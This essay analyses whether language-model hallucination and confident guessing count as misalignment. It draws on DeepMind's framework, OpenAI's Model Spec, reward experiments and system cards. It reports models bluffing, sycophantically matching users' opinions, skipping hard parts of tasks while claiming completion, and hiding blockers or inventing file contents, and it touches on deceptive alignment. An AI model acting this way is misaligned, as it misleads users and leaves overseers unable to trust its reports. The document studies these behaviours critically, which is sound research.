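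Parts of the paper support the wide reading. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a bad reward, and flaws in the model's own processing. They apply both to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, citing a study in which an assistant's opinion of an argument matched the user's 80% of the time. Raters may have rewarded agreement, and part of the model may infer the user's opinion and adjust its verdict to match. One could explain guessing in the same way, with a right-or-wrong reward as the incorrect input.

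But under the wide reading, hardly any hallucinations count as mistakes, and this conflicts with another of their examples. They classify it as a mistake when an AI misses sarcasm and recommends glue to keep cheese on a pizza, though that failure also has a cause inside the model. They say mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so the important question seems to be whether the AI had what it needed to see the problem. This favours the narrow reading, under which most errors about obscure subjects are known and most errors that resemble true recall are not.

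The narrow reading still doesn't specify how sure the model must be that its answer is wrong. A model that guesses a random birthday and registers the odds against it comes close to knowing that the answer is wrong, but a model that is 60% confident in its answer does not.

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 unrelated questions, each with 60% confidence. It can't tell which answers are wrong, but about 400 will be, and the number will almost certainly fall between 350 and 450. Similarly, a manufacturer who ships 1,000 parts with a 40% failure rate doesn't know whether any one part will fail, but he knows that hundreds will. Knowing that each answer is only probably right can therefore amount to knowing that a policy of answering at those odds will produce many false answers, provided something in the model or its training tracks the overall error rate as well as the uncertainty of each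 answer.

### How much harm a wrong answer does

Shah and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm large enough to significantly affect humanity, and an invented birthday does not come close to that. However, they say the four areas apply to harms from AI in general. Their examples of lesser harms include biased loan decisions and the joke at the funeral, so an ordinary false answer can fall within the four areas if it harms someone.

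The short definition also requires the AI to know that it is causing harm, not just that its answer is false. The experiments on registered uncertainty didn't test whether models know this. The longer definition is easier to meet, because the harm only needs to result from an intrinsic reason. If a model guesses a drug dose and the patient is injured, the guess could be misaligned under this definition even if nothing in the model represented the danger.

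Both definitions require actual harm, so the verdict on a single answer depends on luck. Two people might receive the same invented dose, and only one might check it. A developer deciding what to fix would do better to consider expected harm over many answers. If only one wrong answer in 10,000 did serious damage, a service that gave a million wrong answers a day would still do serious damage 100 times a day. The policy that produces wrong answers therefore matters even if most of them are harmless and any particular one is little cause for worry.

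### What developers say they want and what they reward

Some developers publish what they want their models to do. OpenAI does this mainly in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

One of the Spec's examples uses MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters computed from text by a standard formula. A model may well have memorized the hash of "hello", because it appears in many programming tutorials. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" breaks the rule, and giving one without qualification is worse.

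The ranking alone doesn't rule out guessing, because it is compatible with any error penalty above zero. The Spec's rule of thumb is more useful here. It tells the model to communicate uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when the doubt is greater or an error would have worse consequences. A bluff about anything the user will act on breaks this rule.

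OpenAI also discourages giving up too soon. When a user asks a hard competition maths problem, a model violates the Spec if it replies only that the question is too hard or if it confidently gives a wrong solution. A model that offers a flawed solution and points out the assumption it is unsure of has only "minor issues". The company apparently wants its models to attempt difficult questions and be frank about the result, which conflicts with bluffing more than with guessing.

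Binary grading reduces the Spec's five ranks to two, right answers and everything else. A developer that trains or selects a model by such scores therefore rewards something different from what it says it wants. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present the Spec as a goal rather than a description of how the models already behave. They call it "a north star" and write that OpenAI is still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it.

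Arguably, the reward is better evidence of what a company intends than its stated aims. A reader replying to a post on the blog Thing of Things writes that companies chose training methods that reinforce guessing because users don't like to hear "I'm not sure". In the reader's view, the AI is aligned with what the company really wants, and "the unaligned entity here is the company". This would explain why guessing has lasted so long, and people often judge an employer's priorities more by its bonuses than by its mission statement.

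If a developer intended whatever it rewarded, no reward could be a mistake. But Shah and colleagues count such mistakes as a source of misalignment, which they call specification gaming: a flawed reward or flawed training data gives an AI incentives that its designers didn't want. They therefore rely on what the designers would endorse. OpenAI researchers have argued publicly against rewarding guesses, which is good evidence that at least some of the company's designers don't endorse guessing.

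The reader's argument becomes stronger as time passes, though. If a company didn't realize that its rewards taught guessing, it didn't intend the result. But if it has known for years, could change the rewards, and keeps them because accuracy helps sell its models, then it has accepted the guesses, and harm from them is no longer clearly against its intent.

Such harm doesn't fit well into any of DeepMind's areas. It resembles a structural risk, because competition on leaderboards puts the same pressure on every developer. But Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it, and a single company can change how it rewards its own models.

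### One answer and the policy behind it

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95% confident in its answers to 60 of 100 questions and 10% confident in the rest. If it answers everything, it gets 61 right and 39 wrong on average. If it answers only when it is more than 75% confident, it averages 57 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Binary grading gives the first policy 61 points and the second 57. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the scores are 22 and 54.

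Three of the wrong answers occur under both policies. The model had good grounds for them and no internal sign that they were doubtful, so they are honest mistakes even when they come from a model that guesses at everything. The other 36 occur only because the model answers however unsure it is. That policy also produces four right answers, which harm nobody.

Someone who sees one wrong answer can't tell which group it belongs to, and someone who sees one of the four lucky answers will find nothing wrong. The answer and the policy therefore need to be judged separately. DeepMind's definitions allow this because a mistake is a short sequence of outputs, whereas alignment, according to Shah and colleagues, is a property of the model that one can assess by examining the model itself.

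By their test, a policy of stating doubtful answers as if they were certain is misaligned because it does harm over many answers, its causes lie in the model and its training, and it goes against what developers such as OpenAI say they want. This verdict relies on evidence that rewards can teach guessing and that most models can abstain selectively when a prompt invites them to. It covers only errors the model had some means of avoiding, so the three honest mistakes would remain even if a developer removed the policy entirely.

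The verdict of misalignment also sounds more sinister than it is. Shah and colleagues say the key driver of misalignment is that the AI is an adversary, and nobody has shown that a model that bluffs about a birthday is working against the person who asked. Their broad definition covers such a model because it includes learned biases, which don't require a hostile aim.

### Misalignment without hostile aims

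Several writers had already classed hallucination as misalignment for similar reasons. In his Astral Codex Ten post on "shameless guesses", Scott Alexander calls it "a story about alignment". He is replying to people who say that hallucinations prove AIs are too stupid to be dangerous. He thinks guessing shows that a model is good at the task it was trained to do, and that developers have failed to make that task match their wish for useful advice.

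Alexander's account of the training is less convincing. He places the incentive to guess in pretraining, where he says wrong guesses go unpunished, but the pretraining loss does penalize misplaced confidence. If any of a thousand surnames could come next, a model that gives "Smith" a probability of 90% will do much worse on average than one that spreads its probability over all of them. Right-or-wrong scoring after pretraining better explains why the habit of guessing survives. Alexander's conclusion still holds with this correction. His claim that AIs "understand the game they're actually playing" needs more evidence, since rewards can build a habit in a system that doesn't understand it is in a game.

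Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* separates being unable to do something from having learned the wrong goal. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't, and the child was wearing one. The post treats hallucination as a case of learning the wrong goal, because models can produce the words "I don't know" and can to some extent tell when they are unsure. It warns that people who confuse the two will underestimate what an AI can do. Unlike a drone that kills only by chance because it can't aim, one that has learned the wrong target becomes more dangerous as its aim improves.

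A drone that hunts hats is a poor comparison for a model that guesses, because the model isn't aiming at falsehoods. A closer comparison is a drone that earned points for hitting soldiers and lost none for hitting anyone else, so it learned to fire at blurry shapes. It has the right target and performs well on a clear day, but it fires with too little certainty. Its developer could correct this by penalizing wrong hits, without teaching it a new target.

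One reader of the post objects that if every departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, then every ordinary software bug does too. This reader thinks alignment became worth studying because it named a new risk, that machines might behave as if they were actively hostile. Another reader sees plenty of evidence that AIs make things up to pass tests and almost none that they plot to take over the world.

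Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for both rewarded guessing and a deliberate takeover, but they distinguish between the two. They are most concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In their account, one step towards this is specification gaming, which includes rewarded guessing. The other steps are a lasting unwanted goal and the ability to plan for it, and hallucinations are evidence of neither. The objectors are therefore right that a made-up birthday is little evidence that an AI would attempt a takeover. But it does show that developers can train a model to do something they have asked it not to do.

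Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, makes a more careful case for the same label. It draws mainly on its author's experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts, reported that they had finished and played down the problems. The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that only looks good gets as much reward as good work. He doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals or are sabotaging anything. He attributes the behaviour more to "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb, which resemble DeepMind's "instinctive" bias.

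The post is about unfinished work rather than invented facts, but the comparison is useful. When the author asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, which he takes as a sign that it may have known at some level. The evidence of knowledge is better here than for most hallucinations, because a model can compare its work with the instructions but has no record to check a stranger's birthday against. Even so, the model may have made that comparison only when he asked, and he says it is unclear how readily available the knowledge was beforehand.

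Redwood Research concedes that in many of its examples, it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. It gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like the author's, but expects similar problems to persist where even experts find the work hard to check. By that reasoning, bluffing about simple facts should be among the easier kinds of misalignment to remove, because a grader with the right answer can detect every error.

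### Incentives or inability

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as an unintended outcome of the incentives that training and evaluation create, without accusing models of misalignment. Their explanation requires no claim about what a model knows or wants, and it leads directly to a remedy, which is to change the scoring. It is also compatible with the misalignment view, since an unintended result of a flawed reward is what Shah and colleagues mean by specification gaming. The two accounts can therefore give the same cause and differ only in whether they call the result misalignment.

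They differ more over errors that pretraining leaves behind. A base model that invents a birthday is continuing text plausibly, as its developer trained it to do. A reader of Thing of Things applies this to chatbots. Encyclopedias, scientific papers and books by experts all teach a model to sound sure, and "justified confidence in humans translates into unjustified confidence in AIs". Later training hasn't been strong enough to break the habit, so the reader sees training "working just as you'd expect".

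This explains the confident tone well, without assuming that guessing was rewarded. But it describes what the base model was meant to do. Once a company sells the model as an assistant, what matters is how the company wants an assistant to behave. A habit can be predictable from training without being what the company wants, just as a British driver in France might keep to the left out of habit when he should keep to the right.

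A more serious objection is that models can't do what the misalignment view says they should. In a reply to the Redwood Research post, a reader asks how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. The reader writes that a model would ideally say when it lacked a capability, but "that in itself is a capability that today's models largely lack". If so, many bluffs are mistakes in DeepMind's sense, because the model lacks information about its own limits. The errors that look like true recall fit this description well.

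Researchers at Anthropic provide some support for the general idea. They divided the errors of leading reasoning models into bias (systematic errors) and variance (inconsistent errors). As tasks became harder and the reasoning longer, inconsistency accounted for more of the failures. An AI that fails in this way is what they call "a hot mess" rather than one steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but it consistently answered rather than abstaining. A policy of guessing can therefore produce errors that look like random variance when judged only by their content. Researchers who measure incoherence in this area should score the choice between answering and abstaining separately from the answer itself.

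The reward experiments also show that inability can't explain all of Llama's wrong answers. In tests without documents, Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one that penalized errors, and Llama gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers. Some of the remaining errors were ones it couldn't detect, and others were in answers that were worth attempting.

If inability were the main cause, more capable models should be better at abstaining. But GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, has a far higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. A model can evidently become very capable and still keep guessing, so DeepMind's standard remedy for mistakes, a more capable AI, isn't enough to fix that part of the problem.

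### Where companies file factual guessing

The reports companies publish with new models show how they classify hallucination in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has a chapter called "Hallucinations", about a page long, with one subsection on conversations that users had flagged. The next chapter, "Alignment", is more than 20 pages long, and the assessments of dangerous capabilities come later. OpenAI therefore treats factual hallucination as a safety topic of its own, separate from both alignment and capability.

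The alignment chapter does cover "deceptive interactions with users", with tests that include one for deception in coding and one with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, also keeps hallucinations separate and lists another test, "Blocker Deception", among its alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, has a page on blocker deception too. When OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models, it reported that in two tests they had more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file.

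These headings separate some closely related behaviour. Making up the contents of a file the model couldn't open is classed under deception and alignment, while making up a date it couldn't recall is classed as hallucination. DeepMind's test offers a reason for the difference, because the failed attempt to open the file is in the model's own record of the task, whereas a gap in its memory may leave only a faint internal signal. But that reason doesn't apply to every hallucination, since o1 also had a record of the obstacle when it invented references after reasoning that it couldn't look any up.

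OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar division. It lists the duty to express uncertainty among its rules about honesty and seeking the truth, and puts factual errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, under "Do the best work". A confident wrong guess can break both rules, while an honest mistake breaks only the rule against factual errors.

Anthropic places hallucination closer to alignment. Its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, covers hallucinations along with destructive actions and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card. A companion page, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports that the card counts calibration as part of honesty, and that calibration includes not guessing when confidence is low. On that definition, a bluff is a failure of honesty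 even without intent to deceive.

In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports guessing alongside honesty. It writes that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges them fairly harmless. Anthropic then reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

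If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two models know about equally much, the extra answers must have been wrong slightly more often than right. Mythos 5.1 would then be answering some questions when its chance of being right is just below 50%, the break-even point when a wrong answer loses one point. Measured by accuracy alone, the same change would look like an improvement.
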